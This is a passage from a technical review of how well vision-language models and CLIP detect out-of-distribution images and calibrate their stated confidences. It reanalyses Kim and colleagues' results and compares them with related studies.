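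SSB-Hard largely determines the last column of the table. If the five sets are weighted equally, InternVL2-76B (82.4%) and Claude (81.8%) move ahead of GLM-4v (80.6%), while GPT-4o, Gemini and OpenCLIP keep their order at 92.8%, 91.2% and 87.3%. Many SSB-Hard pictures show ImageNet classes, so some of GPT-4o's apparent errors there may be correct answers. This could be one reason its lead on SSB-Hard is only half as large as on NINCO.

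### Do the dropped replies explain the lead?

Kim and colleagues scored only valid responses, so each generative model was evaluated on a different subset of the test images. GPT-4o's subset contained 85% of them. If GPT-4o tended to give no valid response to the difficult images, its test was easier than that of OpenCLIP, which returns a score for every image.

When OpenCLIP was scored again on only the 19,689 images for which GPT-4o had given a valid response, its AUROC over all outliers rose from 83.54% to 84.32%, which cut GPT-4o's lead from 5.0 to 4.2 points. So this selection of images helped GPT-4o a little but doesn't account for most of its lead.

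A second check used the 5,707 images for which all the generative models except Qwen-VL-Chat had given valid responses:

| Model | NINCO | SSB-Hard | All outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.49 | 77.05 | 86.44 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 86.51 | 69.57 | 82.09 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 83.74 | 73.01 | 81.69 |
| GLM-4v | 77.70 | 68.14 | 74.92 |
| InternVL2-76B | 67.38 | 56.69 | 73.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.24 | 55.44 | 71.99 |

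GPT-4o is still 4.8 points ahead of OpenCLIP, but Gemini's lead shrinks from 2.2 points to 0.4, and on SSB-Hard Gemini is now 3.4 points behind. The claim that generative models beat OpenCLIP on this benchmark therefore depends mostly on GPT-4o. Both checks include only images that the models answered, so unusable replies don't count as errors.

### Ten classes instead of 200

Kim and colleagues repeated the test on 40,568 images from the CIFAR-10 benchmark, with GPT-4o as the only commercial model. The AUROCs over all outliers changed a great deal:

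| Model | ImageNet-200 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.50 | 98.26 |
| InternVL2-26B | 61.63 | 96.66 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 83.54 | 95.98 |
| InternVL2-76B | 74.14 | 94.29 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 50.11 | 93.66 |
| InternVL2-4B | 56.94 | 89.43 |
| GLM-4v | 77.86 | 67.79 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | not given | 31.01 |

LLaVA-v1.6 improved from chance level to 93.66%, and its accuracy on familiar images rose from 2.45% to 83.51%. Qwen-VL-Chat gave enough valid responses to be scored this time, but it performed worse than chance.

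Kim and colleagues conclude that the models work well at low resolution, but acknowledge that the shorter list and broader classes helped. The design can't separate these effects because the pictures, the list and the outliers all changed at once. Shrinking the ImageNet-200 pictures while keeping the 200 names would have tested the effect of resolution more directly. LLaVA's improvement suggests to me that the long list was its main problem, since each reply now needs 11 confidences instead of 201.

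The outliers are also easier. Handwritten digits and house numbers make up 63% of them, and these are easy to tell from objects such as trucks. On CIFAR-100, which Kim and colleagues treat as the only near set, GPT-4o scored 96.64%, OpenCLIP 91.60% and InternVL2-26B 87.72%. InternVL2-26B scores higher than OpenCLIP overall but lower on this harder set, much as the weaker models do on ImageNet-200. GPT-4o's figures cover only two-thirds of the CIFAR-10 images because its other replies were invalid.

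### Does a larger model detect better?

On ImageNet-200, InternVL2's AUROC over all outliers rose from 56.94% with 4 billion parameters to 61.63% with 26 billion and 74.14% with 76 billion. Kim and colleagues attribute this improvement to model size. But on SSB-Hard, which contains the hardest outliers, AUROC barely changed between 4 and 26 billion parameters (52.49% to 52.51%), even though accuracy at naming familiar images rose from 63.46% to 90.22%.

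On CIFAR-10 the order of the two larger models reverses, with the 26-billion-parameter model ahead in both detection and accuracy. The three models also use different language models (Phi-3-mini, InternLM2 and Llama 3), so they differ in more than size. GLM-4v, with 9 billion parameters, beats InternVL2-76B on both near sets of ImageNet-200. Three models from one family are weak evidence for a scaling trend, and someone choosing a detector by parameter count could easily pick the wrong one.

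### A stronger contrastive baseline

OpenCLIP was a modest baseline because it used ViT-B/32, the smallest CLIP size in common use for this task. Its score may also have put it at a disadvantage, since Kim and colleagues presumably used a much sharper softmax than maximum concept matching at temperature 1. OpenCLIP's confidences on familiar images had an expected calibration error of only 0.024, which would be impossible with that method's scores of around 0.005. They may have used the softmax CLIP learns in training, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.01.

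A softmax with a low temperature gives decent probabilities but can rank images badly when the list contains similar names. In an invented example with 200 listed names, a picture of a poodle has a similarity of 0.30 to both "toy poodle" and "standard poodle" and 0.17 to the other 198 names. An outlier has a similarity of 0.26 to its best match and 0.20 to the rest. At a temperature of 0.01, the two poodle names split the probability, so the poodle picture scores 0.50, below the outlier's 0.67. At a temperature of 1, the order is correct, with the poodle picture at 0.0057 and the outlier at 0.0053.

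Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025), in *COOkeD*, tested CLIP detectors on the full ImageNet-200 benchmark with OpenAI's original CLIP weights. Besides maximum concept matching they ran NegLabel, a method from *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2024). NegLabel takes words from the dictionary database WordNet that are as unlike the listed names as possible, and adds them as negative labels. With $K$ listed names and $M$ negative labels, the score is the share of the softmax that goes to the listed names:

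$$S(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{s_i/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{s^-_j/\tau}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the image's similarity to a listed name and $s^-_j$ its similarity to a negative label. An outlier that matches some of the added words loses score to them. The table compares these results with those of Kim and colleagues, as plain averages of the AUROCs over the two near and the three far sets:

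| Detector | Tested by | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, stated confidences | Kim and colleagues | 86.75 | 96.87 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | Kim and colleagues | 81.84 | 90.93 |
| Maximum concept matching, ViT-B/32 | Humblot-Renaux and colleagues | 83.29 | 96.37 |
| Maximum concept matching, ViT-B/16 | Humblot-Renaux and colleagues | 84.60 | 96.90 |
| Maximum concept matching, ViT-L/14 | Humblot-Renaux and colleagues | 87.20 | 97.21 |
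| NegLabel, ViT-B/16 | Humblot-Renaux and colleagues | 86.08 | 97.96 |
| NegLabel, ViT-L/14 | Humblot-Renaux and colleagues | 88.81 | 98.13 |

With an encoder of the same size, the average on far outliers is 5.4 points higher than OpenCLIP's, which removes nearly all of GPT-4o's lead there. With ViT-L/14, even the basic score from 2022 slightly outperforms GPT-4o on both averages, and NegLabel outperforms it by about two points on near outliers. TAG, which averages scores over altered versions of the prompts, has the best near-outlier result of any zero-shot method in the comparison, at 89.43%.

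None of these results is strictly comparable with GPT-4o's, because Humblot-Renaux and colleagues used every image, whereas GPT-4o's figures cover only its valid responses to a quarter of them. This difference probably favours GPT-4o slightly, since OpenCLIP's averages rose by 0.3 points (near) and 0.8 (far) when Kim and colleagues limited it to the images GPT-4o had answered. Sampling error could shift GPT-4o's figures in either direction. On a smaller sample of 4,170 images, its AUROC over all outliers was 89.85% instead of 88.50%, so I wouldn't read anything into a gap of half a point. I would cautiously conclude that GPT-4o and a large CLIP model did about equally well on this benchmark.

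The vision-only baselines could have been stronger too. In the OpenOOD leaderboard results that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues reproduce, CombOOD scores 95.74% on near outliers and 92.57% on far ones. Its near-outlier score is far above GPT-4o's, but it is odd for a detector to do better on near outliers than on far ones. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also couldn't run CombOOD in their further tests because of implementation problems.

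The results on CIFAR-10 are similar. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports AUROCs of 94.78% on near outliers and 99.26% on far ones for AdaNeg, a later method that uses negative labels, on CLIP ViT-B/16. GPT-4o averages 97.02% on near outliers and 98.47% on far ones when Tiny ImageNet is moved back to the near group, as in the benchmark, and again only valid responses are counted. GPT-4o is thus better on near outliers and slightly worse on far ones.

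### What the comparison leaves open

The benchmark suits contrastive models in one respect, because its familiar images are mostly ordinary photographs of objects, which CLIP handles well. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also tried satellite images and textures, holding out some classes as near outliers. The near AUROC of maximum concept matching with ViT-L/14 fell from 87.20% on ImageNet-200 to 81.29% on satellite images and 65.87% on textures. NegLabel scored lower still, with 74.15% on satellite images and 63.69% on textures. A generative model might have an advantage on such images, but Kim and colleagues didn't include any in their tests.

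Negative labels may worsen the detection of near outliers in general. *Harnessing Large Language and Vision-Language Models for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lee, Chen and Wu, 2025) reports from a pilot study that work on CLIP detectors has concentrated on far outliers, possibly at the expense of near ones. NegLabel shows no such trade-off on ImageNet-200, where it improves the averages for both near and far outliers.

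The near AUROC of maximum concept matching with ViT-L/14 drops from 87.20% to 73.28% when the label list contains the 1,000 ImageNet names instead of 200. With the longer list, Kim and colleagues' prompt would require a generative model to write 1,001 confidences per image, and there is no known test of how well that works.

Training data could also have affected the results. The benchmark's pictures were public before the August 2024 version of GPT-4o came out, so the model may have been trained on some of them with their labels. OpenCLIP may have been too, since its training data was two billion image-text pairs from the web. Training on a labelled picture of a caracal would help either kind of model recognise it, but it is unclear how much this would help with rejection. Testing on photographs taken after a model's training data ends would avoid this problem, but Kim and colleagues used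 only existing datasets.

These figures are all for models from 2024. No known study has repeated the test on generative models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether newer ones outperform CLIP. Some recent work instead uses the generative model to assist CLIP. *Vision Also You Need* (2026), for example, prompts a multimodal model over several rounds and combines the result with CLIP, much as *ANTS* does with its generated texts. Contrastive detectors have meanwhile continued to improve. *TINS* (2026) reports an AUROC of 99.93% on iNaturalist with the 1,000-name list, compared with GPT-4o's 97.58% on the shorter list.

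### Cost per image

A contrastive model embeds the class names once. After that, each picture needs one pass through the image encoder and 200 similarity calculations, which take almost no time.

A generative model has to read the instructions and write out its confidences for every picture. For InternVL2-76B, Kim and colleagues count 5,350 tokens of text input, 256 for the image and 1,936 of output, or 7,542 in all. They estimate the computation as the number of parameters in the language model times the number of tokens:

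$$7\times10^{10}\times 7{,}542\approx 5.3\times10^{14}$$

The image encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14 has roughly 300 million parameters and processes 257 tokens per image, so the same rule gives about $8\times10^{10}$. InternVL2-76B therefore needs nearly 7,000 times as much computation per image, yet it is worse at detecting outliers. The rule is crude, but no reasonable correction would eliminate such a large difference.

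The sizes of the commercial models aren't public, but Kim and colleagues report what they paid to run them. For 4,170 images, they paid $73 for GPT-4o, $193 for Gemini and $228 for Claude, or about 1.8, 4.6 and 5.5 cents per image. At GPT-4o's rate, a service that checks a million images would pay about $17,500 a day if it did so daily.

Prices have changed since 2024. Most of the prompt is identical for every picture, so a provider could reduce the input cost by storing the processed text and reusing it. The output cost is harder to reduce. At the prices Kim and colleagues list for GPT-4o, an output token costs four times as much as an input token, and with InternVL2's token counts, the written confidences would account for more than half of the bill. A prompt that asks only for a class or a rejection would avoid most of that cost, but it would not produce a graded score.

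## Are the confidences that models state calibrated?

Having a model write out 201 confidences per image is worthwhile only if they give more information than the verdict alone. Confidences are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. By the usual measure, GPT-4o is well calibrated on familiar images. But a model that wrote only 0 and 100 would also do fairly well on that measure if it was usually right.

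### Results on familiar images

Kim and colleagues computed the expected calibration error (ECE) and the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) on the familiar images of ImageNet-200, again counting only valid responses. The table gives ECE in percent and AURC multiplied by 1,000. Lower is better for both.

The last two columns give reference values for the AURC, calculated from each model's accuracy $p$. Kim and colleagues don't report these values. A model that ranked its answers at random would have an AURC of $1-p$ on average. A model that ranked every wrong answer below every right one would have an AURC of about $1-p+p\ln p$.

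| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AURC | AURC, random order | AURC, perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 87.41 | 2.39 | 21.95 | 126 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 89.78 | 2.42 | 18.64 | 102 | 5 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 88.84 | 3.09 | 30.66 | 112 | 6 |
| GLM-4v | 69.41 | 3.24 | 87.57 | 306 | 52 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 2.45 | 4.40 | 887.86 | 976 | 885 |
| InternVL2-76B | 88.30 | 5.52 | 75.25 | 117 | 7 |
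| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.06 | 7.20 | 78.10 | 139 | 10 |
| InternVL2-26B | 90.22 | 9.01 | 92.98 | 98 | 5 |
| InternVL2-4B | 63.46 | 22.48 | 282.95 | 365 | 77 |

GPT-4o and OpenCLIP perform about equally well. GPT-4o has the lower AURC, but OpenCLIP's AURC fell to 19.81 when Kim and colleagues scored it on only the images that GPT-4o had answered. The remaining gap of about one point is smaller than the sampling noise. On the smaller sample of 4,170 images, GPT-4o's AURC was 10.14.

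InternVL2-76B is nearly as accurate as GPT-4o, but its AURC is four times as high. Kim and colleagues conclude that it assigns high confidence to images it misclassifies. InternVL2-26B is the most accurate model in the table, but its confidences separate its correct answers from its wrong ones hardly better than chance, so dropping its least confident answers would avoid few of its errors.

The AURC can also be misleading, because it depends on how many answers are wrong as well as on how well the confidences rank them. LLaVA-v1.6 has a very poor AURC of 888 because 97.55% of its answers are wrong. Its ranking is fine, since the best AURC that any ranking could achieve at that error rate is 885.

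### How a score with two values behaves

Kim and colleagues plotted the membership scores of GPT-4o and InternVL2-76B and found that most were at 0% or 100% after the softmax. GPT-4o had some scores in between, and InternVL2-76B had almost none. An ECE of 5.52% seems surprisingly low at first for such crude scores.

Suppose a model's score is always exactly 1 or 0. It gives 1 to a share $a$ of familiar images, which it accepts into a listed class, and 0 to the rest, which it rejects. A rejected familiar image adds nothing to the ECE, because its confidence is 0 and its accuracy is also 0, so the two agree. Among the accepted images the confidence is 1 and the accuracy is $p/a$, so the ECE is

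$$\mathrm{ECE}=a\left(1-\frac{p}{a}\right)=a-p$$

With such scores, the expected calibration error (ECE) is the share of familiar images that the model puts in the wrong listed class. A model that classifies 90% of familiar images correctly therefore can't have an ECE above 10%, even if its scores don't distinguish its correct answers from its errors.

Wrong rejections do not count as errors in this measure, which explains some odd results. On the CIFAR-10 benchmark, GLM-4v had the best ECE of all the models, at 0.59%, although it classified only 35.96% of familiar images correctly and rejected most of the others. Qwen-VL-Chat, which was confidently wrong about listed classes, had an ECE of 76.82%. If the ECE used the confidence in whatever answer the model chose, including "none of these classes", a confident wrong rejection would count as a full error. InternVL2-76B's ECE on ImageNet-200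 would then be about 11.7%, and LLaVA-v1.6's could be close to 98%.

The AUROC formula for plain yes/no answers, $(1+a-b)/2$, also applies here, where $a$ is the share of familiar images accepted and $b$ is the share of outliers accepted. A random familiar image scores higher than a random outlier with probability $a(1-b)$, and the two tie with probability $ab+(1-a)(1-b)$. Each tie counts as half. FPR@95 equals $b$ if $a$ is at least 95%, and 100% otherwise.

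These formulas reproduce InternVL2-76B's published results. On the smaller sample, its AUROC is 75.30% and its FPR@95 is 44.46%, so $a$ = 2 × 0.7530 − 1 + 0.4446 = 95.06%. Accuracy plus ECE, which should also equal $a$, independently gives 89.09% + 5.97% = 95.06%. Kim and colleagues don't report this share themselves.

If the model had rejected one more familiar image, its FPR@95 would have been 100% instead of 44.46%. It gave valid responses to 385 familiar images in that sample. The percentages correspond to 343 images in the right class, 23 in a wrong class and 19 rejections, so the model accepted 366 images. That is the smallest number that meets the 95% requirement, since 95% of 385 is 365.75.

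On the larger sample the share fell just short:

| InternVL2-76B tested on | Familiar images accepted (accuracy + ECE) | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% sample of the benchmark | 95.06% | 75.30% | 44.46% |
| 25% sample of the benchmark | 93.82% | 74.14% | 100.00% |
| images in the 25% sample that all models answered | 96.44% | 73.00% | 50.44% |

The sample with an FPR@95 of 100% does not have the lowest AUROC. The formula gives $b$ = 45.5% on the 25% sample, about the same as on the smaller one, so the model's behaviour hardly changed. A user who followed InternVL2-76B's verdicts would accept about 94% of familiar images and 46% of outliers. The threshold is useless only because FPR@95 requires accepting 95% of familiar images.

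The same explanation applies to the other figures of 100% in the ImageNet-200 results. GLM-4v and LLaVA-v1.6 classify so few familiar images correctly, and have such low ECEs, that they must reject far more than 5% of those images.

GPT-4o probably rejects more than 5% of familiar images too, since its accuracy and ECE add up to only 92.20%. Its FPR@95 is nonetheless 23.50%, because it doesn't give every rejected image the same numbers, so a threshold can fall between them. The centipede's score, for example, is tiny but still above that of an image with 0 for every listed class and 100 for the rejection option. On the smaller sample, Kim and colleagues also computed the share of outliers accepted when the threshold keeps only 90% of familiar images. For InternVL2-76B the share is 44.46% at both thresholds, since no score lies between them, while for GPT-4o it drops from 19.34% to 15.62%.

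Claude is an intermediate case. If a model's confidence score took only two values, AUROC and FPR@95 would imply the same share of familiar images accepted on every outlier set. This holds for InternVL2-26B, at 99.2%. For Claude, the implied share ranges from 94.6% on SSB-Hard to 99.1% on iNaturalist, so its scores must have some gradation, though its AURC suggests that the gradation isn't very informative.

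### Is the softmax or the model responsible?

The scores in these calculations are not the numbers that the models wrote. Kim and colleagues put the written numbers, which run from 0 to 100, through a softmax. Suppose a model writes 55 for one class, 45 for another and 0 for everything else. At a temperature of 1, the softmax gives

$$\frac{e^{55}}{e^{55}+e^{45}+199}\approx\frac{1}{1+e^{-10}}\approx 0.99995$$

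and leaves 0.00005 for the other class. A model that is right 55% of the time when it writes such numbers is perfectly calibrated, but after the softmax it looks wildly overconfident. The published ECE therefore describes the model and the formula together. Dividing each number by the sum of all of them would have kept the 0.55.

Kim and colleagues don't give a temperature. They describe the score as a plain softmax, which normally means a temperature of 1, and a later formula contains a $\tau$ without a value. Their results show that the temperature was well below 10. At 10, a reply with 100 for one class and 0 for the other 200 options would score 0.991 instead of 1. If every accepted image had that score, InternVL2-26B's ECE on the smaller sample would be 7.2%, but they report 8.12%, which is what scores of exactly 1 would produce. Even at a temperature of 5, the softmax would have turned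 the 0.55 into 0.88.

Exaggeration alone wouldn't harm the ranking, because a softmax keeps the order of the gaps, but rounding does. In the usual double-precision arithmetic, $1+e^{-g}$ is stored as exactly 1 once the gap $g$ exceeds about 37 points, so a confident acceptance in which a listed class leads by 40 points gets the same score as one in which it leads by 100. Confident rejections can keep distinct scores, because a computer can store $e^{-40}$ and $e^{-100}$ as different numbers.

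That asymmetry helps separate the two causes for InternVL2-76B. An FPR@95 of 100% requires at least 5% of the familiar images to share the lowest score in the test. The softmax would have given these images different scores if the model had written different numbers for them. Unless the scoring code rounded small values to zero, the model must have written the same numbers for each image, presumably 100 for the rejection option and 0 for all the listed classes. So the lowest scores are extreme mostly because of the numbers the model wrote.

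The written scores that Kim and colleagues print for InternVL2-26B look similar. The model gave 99.99 to "tree frog" for a picture of a tree frog, but it also gave 99.99 to "spider web" for a spider, which was not on the list, and 100 to "none of these classes" for a bucket, which was on the list. These scores are already so close to the maximum that the softmax can hardly make them more extreme.

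The scoring matters more for GPT-4o. It gave the bald eagle a confidence of 98.75. For a bird that belonged to none of the listed classes, it gave 94.72 to "lorikeet" and 8.65 to "toucan". The top confidence is slightly higher for the familiar image, but after the softmax both images score exactly 1. Kim and colleagues chose these two examples as illustrations, and the prompt for them also asked for an explanation, so they can't show how often this happens. They do show that GPT-4o's stated confidences can differ between images when its scores don't.

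In another experiment, which adds more class names to the prompt, Kim and colleagues compared three ways of computing the score for InternVL2-26B. The AUROCs over all outliers were 93.19%, 93.19% and 93.26%. They attribute the similarity to the models' tendency to put high confidence on a single class. But all three formulas start from the same softmax, so the comparison doesn't show what the softmax removes. Kim and colleagues have released the models' replies, so anyone could test this directly by recomputing the AUROC and ECE from the written numbers, without new queries.

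### Other studies of stated confidence

Language models have long been found to overstate their confidence when they give it as a number. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) tested text-only models on eight datasets of reasoning questions. Most of the stated confidences were multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%. People express confidence in a similar way, and the models may have learned the habit from human text. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna had average ECEs above 0.377.

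That is many times the ECE of most models in Kim and colleagues' test, but the models may state high confidence in much the same way in both cases. A model that always writes 90% has an ECE of 0.4 on questions it gets right half the time, and an ECE of zero on pictures it names correctly nine times out of ten. The 200 ImageNet classes are easy for these models, so a model that is always confident can have a low ECE on them.

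Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Overconfidence is Key*, extended this question to vision-language models. Like other early work, they asked for one confidence per answer instead of one per class, and they didn't test outlier detection. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found that stated confidences were still miscalibrated across a range of vision-language models and ways of presenting the same information. Models that reason with images before they answer were notably better calibrated. The paper also proposes first asking the model for its confidence in what it sees, and then for its overall confidence.

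Image quality strongly affects calibration. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* describes an earlier, 2025 test of GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on noisy, blurred and heavily compressed pictures at five levels of severity. The models were always overconfident, and their ECE rose as the pictures got worse. Calibration was better where the models refused more often. This resembles the free rejections in Kim and colleagues' results, because a model can improve its calibration by avoiding the images it would get wrong.

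That test couldn't compare the written confidences with token probabilities, which the three commercial services didn't provide. *Small Vision-Language Models* could, because it used open models. Their token probabilities detected errors well, but their written confidences did no better than chance.

This gap may not apply to GPT-4o. The two models are small, and GPT-4o's written confidences rank its answers on familiar images quite well, unlike theirs. Earlier work on text models points the other way. *Small Vision-Language Models* cites a 2023 result that, after training on human feedback, stated confidences can be better calibrated than estimates of a model's internal probabilities from repeated samples. Confidences can also be well calibrated but rank answers poorly, or the reverse.

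It is hard to tell how much has changed since 2024. Models that reason with images get better results, which suggests that newer systems may state more useful confidences. But *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) still calls overconfidence a consolidated finding, though it studies text-only models. It gives the models short stories that either do or don't settle a yes/no question, and compares three ways to express doubt: a word such as "might", a refusal to answer, and a low number on a scale from 1 to 5. Researchers have usually studied refusals and numbers separately. If a prompt offers a rejection option and also asks for a confidence for every class, a model can express the same doubt about a blurry image of a centipede by rejecting the image or by lowering its numbers.

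### Does calibration carry over to outliers?

*Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation* (2025) uses a common definition of good calibration, in which each candidate answer has its own stated confidence, much like in Kim and colleagues' prompt. The correct answer should get the highest confidence and the wrong answers low ones. No listed class is correct for an outlier, so the definition applies to outliers only if the rejection option counts as a candidate. It also requires a wide gap between the confidences of right and wrong answers, which a model that writes only 100 and 0 achieves whenever it is right.

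In Kim and colleagues' data, a model's ECE on familiar images predicts its rank on outliers surprisingly well. On ImageNet-200, if LLaVA-v1.6 is left out, the generative models have the same order by ECE as by AUROC over all outliers, from GPT-4o (2.42% and 88.50%) down to InternVL2-4B (22.48% and 56.94%). The same is true on CIFAR-10 if GLM-4v is left out. Both excluded models reject most familiar images, which makes their ECE misleadingly low.

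This agreement probably arises because a model that picks a listed class too often does badly on both ECE and AUROC. For a two-valued score, the ECE is the share of familiar images that the model puts in a wrong listed class, and the AUROC falls with the share of outliers that it puts in any listed class. The evidence for the agreement comes from seven models on one benchmark and six on the other, with several models in common. The agreement might help someone choose between models when no outliers are available for testing, as long as they also check how many familiar images each model rejects.

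On the smaller sample, InternVL2-76B's confidence when it chose a listed class was close to its accuracy on familiar images, but far too high once outliers were included. It put 366 familiar images in a listed class with practically full confidence and was right for 343 of them, or 94%. It also put 1,632 of the 3,671 outliers in a listed class with the same confidence. Over the whole sample, its choice of a listed class was therefore right for only 343 of 1,998 images, or 17%.

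That sample has almost ten outliers for every familiar image, far more than most applications would see. With equal numbers of both, InternVL2-76B would be right 64% of the time when it gave full confidence, and InternVL2-26B 53%. GPT-4o placed far fewer outliers in a listed class, and would be right between 78% and 85% of the time when it chose one. The range is wide because Kim and colleagues don't report how many familiar images GPT-4o rejected.

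This problem also affects models that aren't generative. How often a confident answer is right depends on the proportion of outliers among the images, which no measurement on familiar images can determine. OpenCLIP's ECE of 2.39% likewise doesn't measure its calibration when outliers are present.

Recalibration on familiar images wouldn't help with detection either. The usual methods learn a rule that replaces each confidence with a more realistic one. For InternVL2-76B, such a rule would replace every confidence of 1 with about 0.94, which would bring the ECE on the same familiar images close to zero. But the accepted outliers would get 0.94 too, so they would still tie with the accepted familiar images and the AUROC would stay at 75.30%.

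## Why do models place outliers in one of the listed classes?

A hallucinated acceptance occurs when a model places an outlier in a listed class. Kim and colleagues counted these on the smaller sample of the ImageNet-200 benchmark, using their usual prompt with the rejection option. GPT-4o rejected 83.92% of the outliers, InternVL2-76B 55.54% and InternVL2-26B only 26.88%. The models placed the remaining 16% to 73% in one of the 200 classes.

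These percentages cover valid responses only. InternVL2-26B gave a valid response to 2,236 of the 3,770 outliers, so in absolute numbers it accepted about as many as InternVL2-76B (1,635 against 1,632).

Because both InternVL2 models' scores are practically two-valued, their FPR@95 on this sample gives the share of outliers accepted from each set:

| Outlier set | InternVL2-26B accepted | InternVL2-76B accepted |
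|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (near) | 94.34% | 71.02% |
| NINCO (near) | 82.73% | 51.28% |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 47.91% | 14.27% |
| iNaturalist (far) | 38.03% | 2.20% |
| Textures (far) | 28.86% | 10.76% |

Whether InternVL2-76B places an outlier in a listed class depends heavily on whether the list includes something similar. It did so for 2% of the plants in iNaturalist and 51% of the NINCO pictures. A general tendency to accept outliers would have produced similar rates for plants and animals.

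### A spider labelled "spider web"

InternVL2-26B labelled a NINCO picture of *Araneus gemma*, an orb-weaving spider, "spider web" with a confidence of 99.99. The 200 class names include "tarantula" and "spider web" but no name for this spider. The model's explanation describes a spider on a green plant with a web in the background, and gives the web's clear visibility as the reason for the high confidence.

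The model described a spider and then chose "spider web", the name of an ImageNet class, rather than mistaking the spider for another animal. If the picture does contain a web, this may not be an error, and the picture should probably not be in NINCO. Otherwise, the model described a web that wasn't there, which happened to match a name on the list.

A written explanation is also weak evidence of why a model chose a class. LLaVA-v1.6 correctly gave "ostrich" a score of 99.99 for a picture of an ostrich, but wrote in its explanation that an ostrich is not a bird.

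### Coarse recognition

Kim and colleagues argue that models detect outliers better when they interpret the picture in more detail. GPT-4o's explanations mention plumage and beak colour and compare the animal with several listed classes, while InternVL2-26B's explanations are general. A model that identifies an animal only as "a spider" has less information for deciding whether a listed name fits.

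The evidence is mixed and consists of a handful of selected examples. LLaVA-v1.6 gave the coarsest descriptions, which led it to reject familiar images. For example, it described a junco, one of the 200 listed classes, as "a bird" and concluded that the image belonged to none of them. GPT-4o described a green bird in detail and still placed it among the lorikeets, although the benchmark counts the image as an outlier. Coarse recognition can explain why a model makes mistakes, but not why InternVL2-26B, which was the most accurate at naming familiar images, mostly errs by accepting outliers.

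### Position in the list

In the class-order experiment on InternVL2-26B, putting the true class's group first raised accuracy and AUROC relative to the original list, while putting it last or randomizing the order lowered them. Kim and colleagues infer that the model prioritizes names it reads early. They suggest it learned this from its training captions, which tend to mention a picture's objects near the beginning, but they didn't test that.

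The classes were always listed in random order for outliers, so the experiment provides little evidence about hallucinated acceptance. A direct test would put the group of classes most similar to each outlier first or last in the list, such as the wild mammals for a caracal, and count the acceptances.

The position of the rejection option could matter too. In the replies that Kim and colleagues print, it comes after all the class names, which would make it less likely to be chosen if the model favours early names. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When No Answer Is Correct*, tested the effect of position on a much shorter list. They removed the right answer from multiple-choice questions about videos and put "None of the above" in each of the four positions in turn. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, chose it least often in first place (18.2% of the time), compared with 27.6% in second, 29.6%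 in third and 24.0% in last.

### Training that favours an answer

Kim and colleagues also suggest two causes in the models' training, without testing either. One is that generative models, unlike CLIP, are rarely trained on text that doesn't fit the image, so they may treat any name in the prompt as a likely match. But training on matching images and texts is standard for generative models, so it can't easily explain why InternVL2-26B accepted 73% of outliers and GPT-4o only 16%.

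The other suggested cause is alignment, the later training that adapts a model's replies to what people want. It may have made the models less likely to give an answer outside the options in the prompt. Training on multiple-choice questions where one of the options is always right could have the same effect, and *Unsolvable Problem Detection* provides some experimental evidence for this.

### Questions without a right answer

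Miyai and colleagues built this benchmark from MMBench, a collection of multiple-choice questions about images. For absent answer detection (820 questions), they removed the correct option. For incompatible answer set detection (919 questions), they replaced all the options with those of another question. For incompatible visual question detection (356 questions), they paired the question with an unrelated image.

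The experiment used three prompts: one that gives no hint that the question may be unanswerable, one that adds a rejection option such as "None of the above", and one that tells the model to answer "None of the above" if every option is wrong.

To score a point for dual accuracy, a model must answer the original question correctly and reject the altered version. It must do both under every rotation of the options, so one lucky guess is not enough. A reply counts as a rejection if it states that no option fits, states that the model cannot answer, or names the removed answer. Below are the dual accuracies of six of the seven models on absent answer detection, along with each model's ceiling, which is its accuracy on the original questions with a prompt that favours them.

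| Model | Ceiling | No hint | Rejection option | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74.4% | 0.6% | 38.8% | 37.1% |
| CogVLM-17B | 71.5% | 0.5% | 39.3% | 3.8% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 68.5% | 17.8% | 17.2% | 25.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 76.7% | 18.3% | 18.2% | 38.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 84.3% | 53.2% | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4V | 80.0% | 49.0% | 50.5% | 56.1% |

These results are from the first version, of March 2024. Miyai and colleagues published a revised version in July 2025 under a new subtitle.

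The rejection option greatly improved the scores of LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM but lowered LLaVA-NeXT-34B's from 53.2% to 29.9%. Miyai and colleagues suspect that "None of the above" was never the right answer in LLaVA-NeXT's training questions, though they couldn't check because its training recipe wasn't public. The prompt may also have contributed, because it told the model to reply with only the letter of an option, which left no way to name an answer missing from the list.

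In a more informative experiment, they fine-tuned both LLaVA-NeXT models on 10,000 questions, of which 20% lacked the correct option and 20% had an unrelated picture. Dual accuracy on absent answers rose to 63.8% for the larger model and 47.6% for the smaller one, about nine points above the best prompt for each. When they increased the share of ordinary questions in the training data, the models rejected fewer unanswerable ones. This is the best evidence that training on questions with a right answer contributes to hallucinated acceptance, although it comes from fine-tuning two models and not from the original training of GPT-4o or InternVL2.

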